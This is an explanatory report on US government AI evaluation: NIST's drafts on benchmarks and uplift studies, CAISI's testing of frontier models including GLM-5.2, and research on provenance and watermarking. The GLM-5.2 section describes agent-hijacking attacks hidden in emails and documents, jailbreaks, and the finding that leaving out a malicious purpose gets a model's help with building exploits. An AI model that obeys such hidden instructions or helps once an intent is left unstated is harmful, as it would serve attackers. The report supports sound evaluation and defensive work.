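Corporate Compliance Insights lists the four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. An organisation first states its objectives and then decides what to measure. In the draft's terms, it tests the system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The permit office might use a benchmark of old questions as one event and a month-long trial with its own staff as another, and gather data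 on accuracy, consistency and the cost of mistakes.

This would let the office include everything the Princeton researchers want, or none of it. Corporate Compliance Insights advises companies to ask whether they learned what they needed to know about their own use of a system from the test, rather than aim to show that it "passed TEVV". That is sensible for an organisation choosing its own tool, but less useful to an insurer or regulator who has to compare many systems. The Box Commons pointed out in its comment on NIST AI 800-2 that certification requires defined pass marks and independent evaluators, and that the draft doesn't cover how to adapt the practices for certification. It also wanted guidance on when to repeat a test, because developers keep updating their models and a score from the day of purchase may not describe the system the office is using six months later.

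## The draft on studies of how much AI helps people do a task

The concern about misuse is what a person can do with a model's help, which benchmarks don't measure because they test the model alone. In an uplift study, some people do a task with an AI system, others do it without, and researchers compare the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on such studies, NIST SP 2400-801, on November 24. "SI" is the government's new term for AI. CAISSI is taking comments until February 22, 2027, so the text may still change.

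Researchers were running uplift studies before NIST published any draft on them. The method comes largely from medicine, where doctors test a drug by giving it to some patients and not to others. It can measure the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. A March briefing by NIST (2026) lists measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic work as one of the agency's tasks, and an uplift study is one way to do that.

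### Why a benchmark can't measure uplift

Suppose the permit office from the benchmark example wants to know whether a chatbot would help residents apply for a building permit. The chatbot answers 90% of a set of test questions correctly. The office then asks 200 residents to fill in an application, and gives half of them the chatbot. Of the 100 residents with the chatbot, 45 produce an application the office could approve, compared with 30 of the 100 without it. The uplift can be expressed as 15 percentage points or as a success rate 1.5 times as high.

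Nobody could have worked out either figure from the model's 90% score on the questions. Residents may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some will get stuck on a step they have to do themselves, such as measuring the back yard. A correct answer also adds nothing if the resident would have found it on the city's website. A new model that scores 95% might therefore help people no more than the old one did.

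### How a study works

A study's results apply only to people like its participants, so researchers first decide whom to recruit. The permit office would want residents who have never applied before. Studies of misuse often recruit novices, because one fear is that a model could make up for their lack of training. Such a study wouldn't show how much the model helps a specialist, who may gain less because she already knows the answers, or more because she asks better questions.

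A computer then assigns each person to a group at random. If residents chose their own group, those good with technology might pick the chatbot, and they might have done better than the others even without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. One group can still end up with more capable people by chance, especially in a small study. Researchers can reduce this problem by sorting participants by experience and then randomising within each level.

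The comparison group usually has ordinary internet access, so the study directly tests marginal risk, the concept that NIST AI 800-1 uses for misuse. If the comparison group had no resources, the chatbot's measured benefit would include help that people could have got from a search engine.

Researchers should fix the outcome measure, including the deadline and what counts as success, before the study starts. With enough possible measures, someone who chooses after seeing the data can usually find one that favours the AI group. Medical researchers guard against this by publishing their plans in advance. They also have checklists for what to include in a trial's protocol (SPIRIT) and its final report (CONSORT). Both would suit uplift studies with little change.

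Blinding is harder than in a drug trial. A patient can take a pill without knowing whether it is a placebo, but everyone knows whether they have a chatbot. People in the internet group might feel disadvantaged without one and give up early, which would make the chatbot look more useful than it is. Graders, though, don't need to know who was in which group, and hiding this from them removes one source of bias.

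Finally, the researchers compare the groups as the computer assigned them. They include residents who had the chatbot and never opened it, because people who ignore a tool may differ from people who use it, and leaving them out would undo the random assignment. In the permit example, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 2 to 28 points. The office could be fairly sure that the chatbot helped, but not whether it helped hardly at all or almost doubled the success rate. This is with 200 people and a task that a third of residents can do anyway. Studies of dangerous capabilities usually have it worse.

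### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used this design in a real laboratory. In a trial that ran from June to August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 or one that had only the internet. The tasks together resembled work that someone could misuse, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence.

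In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This difference is too small to show that the models made people worse at the task. The percentages amount to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

The ratio of the two rates is about 0.8, but with so few successes, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The models could have cut a novice's chance of success by three quarters or nearly tripled it, so the result does not establish that AI doesn't help.

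Some of the data suggest that the models did help. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. If the models had no effect and each task were a separate coin toss, four or more of the five would favour the AI group about 19% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which again includes both a lower success rate with AI and a much higher one.

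The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome because it counts people who succeeded at some tasks and failed at others. But the researchers made it after the trial, and analysts who already know the results have more freedom to choose a method that shows an effect. The estimate is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

The figure of 1.4 also doesn't translate directly into a figure for the whole sequence. If a hypothetical sequence had three independent steps, and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of finishing by 1.4³, or about 2.7. But if nearly everybody failed at one step, help with the other two would barely change the number who finished. The main result can't clearly rule out either case.

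The trial supports a firmer conclusion about absolute success rates. Four successes out of 77 give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%, so most novices like these would have failed even with the models. This is reassuring about the typical novice in mid-2025, but less so about a large population, since a 5% success rate would mean about 50 successes for every thousand people who tried.

### How many people a trial needs

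A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the sum in square brackets is 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436. A trial would need about 320 people per group, or 640 in all, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. By the same approximation, a trial of their size had a little over a one-in-four chance of detecting a real doubling.

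The table shows the number of people per group for other cases.

| Success rate without AI | To detect a rate 1.4 times as high | To detect a rate twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 1,640 | 320 |
| 15% | 640 | 120 |
| 30% | 250 | 40 |

Before they start, researchers have to guess how often people will succeed without AI. If they expect 30% and recruit 40 people per group, they can detect a doubling. If the rate turns out to be 6.6%, the same study will probably find no effect, whatever the model can do. A small pilot helps, but at a true rate of 6.6%, a pilot of 20 people will likely have one or two successes and has about a one-in-four chance of having none.

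One remedy is to use an easier task, so that the success rate is closer to 50%. The study then needs fewer people, but its results are less informative about the hard task that matters. Another is to score how far each person got instead of whether they finished. When Hong and colleagues did this, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI had helped people through the intermediate steps. This method gets more information from each participant, but the harm a person does isn't proportional to how far they get through a dangerous project.

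A study can also have each person do some tasks with AI and some without, in a randomised order. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes much of the variation between people. This design works poorly when someone who has learned a technique from a model can use it later without the model.

Running more trials of the same kind may be the most practical solution. Five laboratories with 130 people each would together have the 640 that a doubling requires, but only if they used the same task, comparison and definition of success. I think that is unlikely without some shared practices, and that the need for them is the best argument for a federal text on the subject.

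### Models, search engines and users that change

In 2026, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, published interviews with 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. The practitioners knew how to run randomised trials but had difficulty applying the method to AI, which, unlike a pill, keeps changing.

Developers update hosted models, sometimes without announcing it. If a model improves halfway through a study, the result is an average over two models and doesn't accurately describe either one. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed version, as long as the developer keeps it available, but that version may be outdated by the last week of the study.

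The comparison condition also changes, because many search engines now put an AI answer above the results. "Internet only" therefore no longer means "no AI" unless somebody blocks those answers. Participants may also use a chatbot on their own phones. Suppose 20% of the permit office's internet group did so and got the full benefit. That group's success rate would rise from 30% to 33%, and the measured uplift would fall from 15 percentage points to 12. Because the number of participants needed depends on the square of the difference, the office would have to recruit about half as many people again to detect the smaller uplift.

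The right comparison depends on what the study is meant to find out. An office deciding whether to buy a chatbot wants to know what it adds to the tools residents already use, including free chatbots. Measuring how much AI in general has changed the danger requires a group that uses no AI, and it is getting harder to recruit people who will work that way for weeks.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and they improve with practice. An average can hide these differences. If half of the residents were experienced users who gained 30 points and the other half gained nothing, the average would still be 15. That would give the permit office a reason to offer a short training course. It would be more worrying in a study of misuse because, unlike average participants, the people to fear choose the project themselves, may have months to spend on it, and can learn to get more out of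 the model.

Researchers can train all participants first, or measure their skill at the start and report results separately for each skill level. Training serves the same purpose as elicitation in a capability evaluation. Separate results are less precise, because an uplift estimate from half of the participants has a standard error about 1.4 times that of an estimate from the whole group.

In 2026, another group of researchers proposed 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI. They apply to general-purpose and specialised systems, and to bare models as well as finished products. This breadth is useful because most of the problems above are the same whether the task is a permit application or a cyberattack. But guidelines this broad leave others to make the decisions that depend on how dangerous the task is.

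### Safety limits and cost

Researchers cannot ethically ask 640 people to carry out the most dangerous tasks, so they use a safe proxy instead, as NIST AI 800-1 suggests. Only specialists can judge how closely the proxy resembles the real task, and some of what they would want to compare is too sensitive to publish. Outsiders may have to trust that the proxy was a good one.

As in other tests for misuse, the researchers also have to decide whether to switch off the model's safeguards. A study could show how much protection the safeguards add by comparing three groups, one using only the internet, one using the model with safeguards and one using it without them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked NIST for much the same comparison. With 320 people per group, the study would need 960 participants.

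These studies are expensive mainly because they need many participants. At a hypothetical $3,000 per participant for pay, supervision and materials, a laboratory trial of 153 people would cost about $460,000, and one of 640 about $1.9 million. Detecting a rise to 1.4 times a base rate of 6.6% would take nearly 3,300 people and cost nearly $10 million. A large AI developer could occasionally afford that, but few universities could. A study that needs only a computer and an afternoon is far cheaper, which may push researchers towards tasks that are convenient to test.

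### Whether a trial can inform a release decision

Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. A developer that waited for them before releasing its model would have delayed the release by more than half a year, counting the trial itself, and by then it would have needed results for a newer model.

A trial of an old model can still help with a decision about a new one, mainly when the trial found that the old model helped people. If novices clearly did better with last year's model, a developer can reasonably assume that a stronger successor will help them at least as much, and can add safeguards without waiting for another trial. If last year's model made no difference, the successor may still help them.

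Developers could use benchmarks to judge whether a trial's result still applies to a new model, by checking whether the new model scores much higher than the one in the trial. This depends on whether benchmark scores track how much a model actually helps people, which one trial can't establish. NIST considers how well pre-deployment evaluations predict real effects an open question.

A developer could instead run the trial while only a limited group of customers has access, and widen the release after seeing the results. Or it could keep a pool of screened volunteers and a ready protocol, so that only the experiment takes time. It might also check the data as they arrive and stop early if the effect is large, as long as it sets the stopping rule beforehand. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate well above the nominal 5%.

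Speed is of limited use if the developer hasn't decided what to do with an uncertain result. Suppose one company restricts a model only if a trial finds a statistically significant uplift, while another restricts it unless the trial rules out a doubling. Given the data from the 153 novices, the first company would release its model without restrictions, because the difference was far from significant. The second would keep its restrictions, because the interval reached 2.8 and so didn't rule out a doubling. The companies would differ only in where they put the burden of proof. Under the first company's rule, a small, cheap trial is the most likely to let the model through, because it is the least likely to detect a real uplift.

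## Government testing of frontier models under voluntary agreements

The Center also runs its own tests on the most capable models, often before the public can use them. It has no legal right to see an unreleased model, so it depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The tests give the government evidence that doesn't come from the company selling the model, but the public rarely sees the results.

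### The agreements

The Center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST lists two reports from that period on pre-release model tests that the institute ran with its British counterpart.

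MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these let CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do other research. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST does not break down this figure, so it could include several rounds of tests on the same model.

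Developers frequently give the Center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the Center convenes. Under its mission statement, the Center leads only unclassified evaluations, so it presumably relies on these other agencies for much of the classified testing.

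Companies also benefit from the testing. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes Microsoft's Natasha Crampton as saying the work would help test the company's frontier models, assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. After tests by the Center and the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had fixed security flaws in an agent product, and Anthropic reported the same year that it had strengthened its filters against dangerous requests.

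There is less recent evidence of such fixes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately. The UK institute may also have found more, since it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

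### What CAISI measured in GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed recent example of its methods. It covers the model's capabilities, its resistance to agent hijacking, and its safeguards against misuse. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission because Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released it on June 16, 2026, as an open-weight model that anyone can download.

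The table shows most of the capability scores, in percent. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's models, GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is another Chinese open-weight model.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
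| CTF-Archive: capture-the-flag exercises | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported software problems | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience: science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond: difficult science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
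| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics tests can no longer distinguish between these models. All five scored between 95% and 99% on two further sets of competition problems. The cyber and software tests are far more informative. Mythos Preview scored well over twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out. The caution is justified. GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by only one point on the science tests, with standard errors of two to three points on each score, and it scored slightly lower on PortBench. Its clearest advantage in the table is on CTF-Archive, where CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the exercises.

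Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagrees, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI created and considers uncontaminated. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but by about 36 on the private PortBench.

GLM-5.2 would likely show a gap like this if its training data had included public test questions. But PortBench also tests a different skill, and harder tasks can widen the differences between scores. Outsiders can't determine the cause because they don't have the test.

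### How CAISI ran the tests and combined the scores

For most of the agent tasks, CAISI used a standard scaffold with a limit on how much text a model could process. PortBench and CTF-Archive each had a budget of one million weighted tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Tokens the model writes count in full, unique input counts at 23%, and total input, including anything the model rereads, counts at a further 2%. For example, an agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 1 million unique tokens, but 20 million in total because it rereads its own history, would use 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens.

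CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. In mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, a larger difference than any gap between the five models on those tests.

CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, such as separate filters. It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models, and didn't try abliteration, which removes refusals by altering the weights. The scores are therefore lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve. Refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench result, because the model never refused when CAISI separately checked ten of those tasks.

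CAISI then combined the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, using the simplest form of item response theory. On its scale, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time.

By this measure, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it about six months behind. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, it was level with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about four months before GLM-5.2.

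These single numbers are convenient, but they don't show a model's particular strengths. On cyber tests, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by about 5 points on CTF-Archive but lost to it by more than 16 on ExploitBench, so neither is consistently better at cyber tasks. The statistical model averages out such differences because it assumes that one ability explains a model's results on every task.

CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, from September 2025, used older benchmarks, including Cybench for cyber skills and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. CAISI still uses their results to place models on the common scale, which works as long as enough models have results on both the old and new tests.

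### Hijacking and safeguards

To test for hijacking, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 in a simulated office and hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, task and hiding place, using a separate set of scenarios so that the final test was fair. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the Center's own tests in January 2025 had shown how much a new attack can change the results. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five independent runs, so it is weak evidence about how the models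 rank in general.

In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether the request stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that clearly stated one. Public jailbreaks did little to change this and often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks without a stated malicious purpose. A criminal could therefore get its help by leaving out the reason for the request.

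GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count against a model's safeguards even if it misled a would-be attacker.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers use for the public, and the Chinese models without any added filters, so the results aren't fully comparable. The choice is reasonable for an open-weight model like GLM-5.2, because that is how it would run if someone downloaded it. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's own online service, so the results don't show how safe that service is. Anyone with the weights can also remove the trained refusals, so even a perfect score on these tests would offer limited protection.

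### How much outsiders could reproduce

The GLM-5.2 assessment follows many of CAISI's own draft practices for benchmarks, described in the section on NIST AI 800-2. CAISI discloses the scaffold, budgets, settings and type of hardware. It ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its users, and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Most of this would help a buyer who wanted to repeat the tests.

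CAISI also gives standard errors, but doesn't say whether they apply to these particular questions or to all similar ones, a distinction that NIST AI 800-3 treats as important. CTF-Archive has 285 exercises and GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, so the simple formula gives a standard error of √(0.393 × 0.607/285) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points. CAISI reports the same figure, so its standard error is probably the wider one, which applies to all similar questions.

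The draft practices also ask evaluators to explain how they will use the results, but CAISI says only that it aimed to assess GLM-5.2 and compare it with other models. Readers can't tell whether the scores were meant to inform federal buyers, trade restrictions or the public, and each use might need different tests.

Eight of the nine capability benchmarks CAISI reports are public. A university with the right hardware could download GLM-5.2 and repeat those tests. It couldn't fully repeat the comparison with the American models, because the versions without system-level safeguards aren't available to the public. The hijacking test and both safeguard tests are private, so the findings on security are the hardest to check.

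CAISI has good reason to keep its 30 cyber requests secret, because if it published them, developers could train models to refuse those and little else. It could still release a few examples, or let an independent group rerun the tests under a confidentiality agreement. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods could let an outsider check a result without seeing the questions or the model's weights.

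### Why results on American models stay private

NIST's list of the Center's publications includes evaluations of DeepSeek models from 2025 and 2026, but the only reports it lists on American models before release are from the Safety Institute's joint tests with the UK. The public assessment of GLM-5.2 includes American models for comparison and shows, for instance, how much better Mythos Preview is at building cyberattacks. But CAISI doesn't publish a similar account of the American models' weaknesses.

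Part of the explanation is that CAISI can download an open-weight model and publish what it likes, but it needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased one. A company might refuse access if a test could reveal its unreleased products to competitors. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models, as quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

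In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the new order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources connected this to a push to give security officials more say over evaluations, and said the White House had CAISI remove its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

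The halt had at least one exception. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so CAISI must have still been working on it after the cover date. An exemption for foreign models would fit this, but neither Hindustan Times nor Transformer mentions one. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, still described the Center as having stopped publishing its research, and noted that in August Congress had begun asking why. The Center's guidance continues to appear, including the November draft on NIST's uplift studies, and the dispute is over test results.

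Security is a good reason to withhold the instructions for a working attack, or to delay a report until the company has fixed the flaw, but it is a weaker reason to withhold everything. Publishing how many serious flaws the Center found, and how many the company fixed, would not help an attacker much, and the UK institute's findings already appear in the companies' own documents. The published reports are also less useful because a buyer can read about the weaknesses of GLM-5.2 in detail but has to rely mostly on American developers' accounts of their own models.

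### What the agreements can't do

The agreements don't let CAISI compel a company to hand over a model or delay its release. If CAISI found a serious problem the day before a launch, it could warn the company and other officials. But Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI's staff.

*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the June order as asking some companies for 30 days to review their frontier models before release. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered" by the voluntary framework. A group of agencies led by the NSA had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities to help make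 that decision.

The government can still restrict a model by other means. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the restriction, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on what happened. The government's power came from export controls, and the main participants were senior political officials.

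MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators objected to this process in a letter on August 3. They called it "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that customers who fear sudden restrictions may switch to Chinese models. They wanted Congress to create a public framework in law. Published criteria would make the process more predictable, though security officials would probably still want to keep the test questions secret.

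The House science committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the Center in law and raise its funding from $10 million to $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the Center will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. More money would pay for more tests, and a legal basis would make the Center harder to abolish, but neither would by itself oblige a company to submit a model.

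### Changes since September 2026

The White House has taken more control of the Center since it became CAISSI. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said the reason was problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November, according to ABC News, the Center still had no permanent leader, and former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

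Critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the Center more influence and money. Both could happen. An evaluator with the president's attention might persuade a company to delay a dangerous model, but the public would have less reason to trust an unpublished finding that the model was safe.

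The rules for the new testing framework are also secret. The White House finalized them in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that they were still unreleased. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined in November to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement it reached with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Outsiders therefore can't compare the government's tests with the practices that NIST recommends to others.

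### Monitoring after release

The Center has also published NIST AI 800-4, a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment. According to NIST, the report summarizes findings from workshops with practitioners and a systematic literature review, and identifies current practices and challenges. It is therefore closer to a survey of the field than to the step-by-step advice in the drafts on misuse and benchmarks.

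The voluntary agreements allow the Center to test a model again after release, which could reveal whether an update has weakened its safeguards. Monitoring how people use the model, however, depends on records that the company holds. With an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, even the developer has no such records for copies that people run on their own computers.

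## The federal report on watermarks, provenance and detection

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), also known as NIST AI 100-4, surveys technical ways to tell whether a camera or a model made a picture found online. Testing a model before release can show what it is able to produce, but doesn't help someone identify the source of a particular picture. NIST prepared the report under section 4.5 of Biden's order and published it that November. Unlike the drafts on misuse and benchmarks, it is final.

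In the report, NIST explains how each technique works, lists its weaknesses and suggests research, but sets no requirements for companies. It concludes that none of the techniques is a comprehensive solution, and that the value of each depends on who uses it and for what.

NIST sorts the techniques into two groups. Provenance data tracking records where content came from, either in a watermark within the content or in metadata stored alongside it. Synthetic content detection aims to determine whether content is synthetic by reading those records, looking for traces left by the generation process, or asking people to judge. The groups overlap, since a hidden watermark is useless without software to detect it. Tracking also works for authentic content, since a camera can record the origin of a photograph it takes.

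An AI company could also store everything its model generates and tell people whether a given item resembles any of it. NIST mentions this option only in a footnote, and it leaves the idea for future work because researchers have barely studied how well it would work or how it would affect privacy.

### A photograph and its signed record

Cameras have long stored details such as the time and exposure in their image files, but anyone with the right software can change those details. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, publishes a free specification for records in which tampering can be detected. It covers images, audio and video.

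Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA.

1. **Capture.** The camera records the time, the device and, if the photographer allows it, the location. It computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes. It then signs the hash and the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera.
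2. **Checking.** The newspaper's software uses a matching public key to confirm that neither the picture nor the record has changed since the camera signed them. A digital certificate links that key to the camera's maker. The software accepts the certificate if it comes from an authority on a list of trusted ones.
3. **Editing.** The picture editor crops and brightens the photograph. The camera's signature doesn't match the new pixels, so the editing program writes a second record that lists the changes and refers back to the original. The program signs this record with its own key.
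4. **Upload.** The newspaper posts the photograph on a social network, which compresses the image and strips out the metadata. Readers see the flood, but the record is gone.

Nobody in this example did anything dishonest. Many platforms strip metadata to protect their users' privacy. The record would also have been lost if the editor had used a program without C2PA support, or if a reader had shared a screenshot.

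The newspaper could have kept a copy of the record in an online database, where readers' software could look it up. An ordinary hash wouldn't find it, because compression changed the file. A perceptual hash, which stays similar when an image looks similar, might find it, but it can also match two different pictures. The newspaper could also have hidden an identifier in the image as a watermark. NIST notes that such databases were not yet widespread, and that C2PA allowed links by perceptual hash or watermark without specifying a method for either.

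Even an intact record shows only that the holder of a key signed the picture and the claims attached to it, not that the claims are true. A camera may apply AI to a photograph before signing it, and it would also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. A thief might also extract the key, which has to be inside the camera because cameras often work offline. Attackers have occasionally compromised certificate authorities, which would let them issue valid certificates under false names.

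Signing pictures works best for organisations that can afford the equipment and manage the keys. Newspapers also buy pictures from freelancers and eyewitnesses, who are less likely to be able to do either. If readers learn to distrust unsigned pictures, they could trust a signed but misleading video of a flood over a genuine unsigned one filmed on a phone.

When NIST wrote its report, the main evaluation of C2PA was the coalition's own analysis of how the system might harm people. NIST recommends further analysis, possibly including red-teaming, and says that metadata schemes in general need testing to see whether they deliver their intended benefits.

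### Counting green words

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter and raw text loses any metadata when someone copies it from one application to another. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from several candidates with different probabilities. In one well-known method, a secret rule uses the preceding text to sort the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, and the model favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but a detector that knows the rule can identify the watermark by counting the green tokens.

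If the text has no watermark, each token has some chance γ of being green, usually a half or less. In a text of T tokens, the expected number of green ones is γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). If the detector counts G green tokens, its score is the number of standard deviations above the expected number:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5 and no watermark, about 100 tokens should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 green tokens, z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach that count. If someone then rewrites the text and the count falls to 108, z is only about 1.1. Roughly one in seven unmarked texts would score that high by chance, so the result is no longer useful evidence of a watermark.

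Length matters because z grows with the square root of T. Reaching a score of 4 takes about 180 tokens at 65% green, as in the original text, and 2,500 at 54%, as in the rewritten text. A detector could collect that many tokens from one long document or by pooling a dozen or so short ones from the same source. Published results fit this pattern. NIST cites research in which repeated paraphrasing cut detection to as little as 20% for texts of about 225 words. In more practical settings, paraphrasing substantially reduced detection for short texts but only slightly for those of more than about 400 words.

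The calculation also assumes that the tokens are independent. A text that repeats one sentence fifty times repeats the green tokens in it each time, so it could get a high score without a watermark.

A watermark needs some freedom in the choice of words. Suppose the method triples the odds of choosing a green token. If green and red tokens are equally likely, the chance of a green one rises from 50% to 75%. But if a red token has a 99% probability because it is the only sensible word, the chance of a green one rises only from 1% to about 3%. An answer to a sum, a famous quotation or a standard legal clause therefore carries hardly any watermark. A developer could strengthen the watermark by favouring green tokens more, but the model would then choose wrong or awkward words more often.

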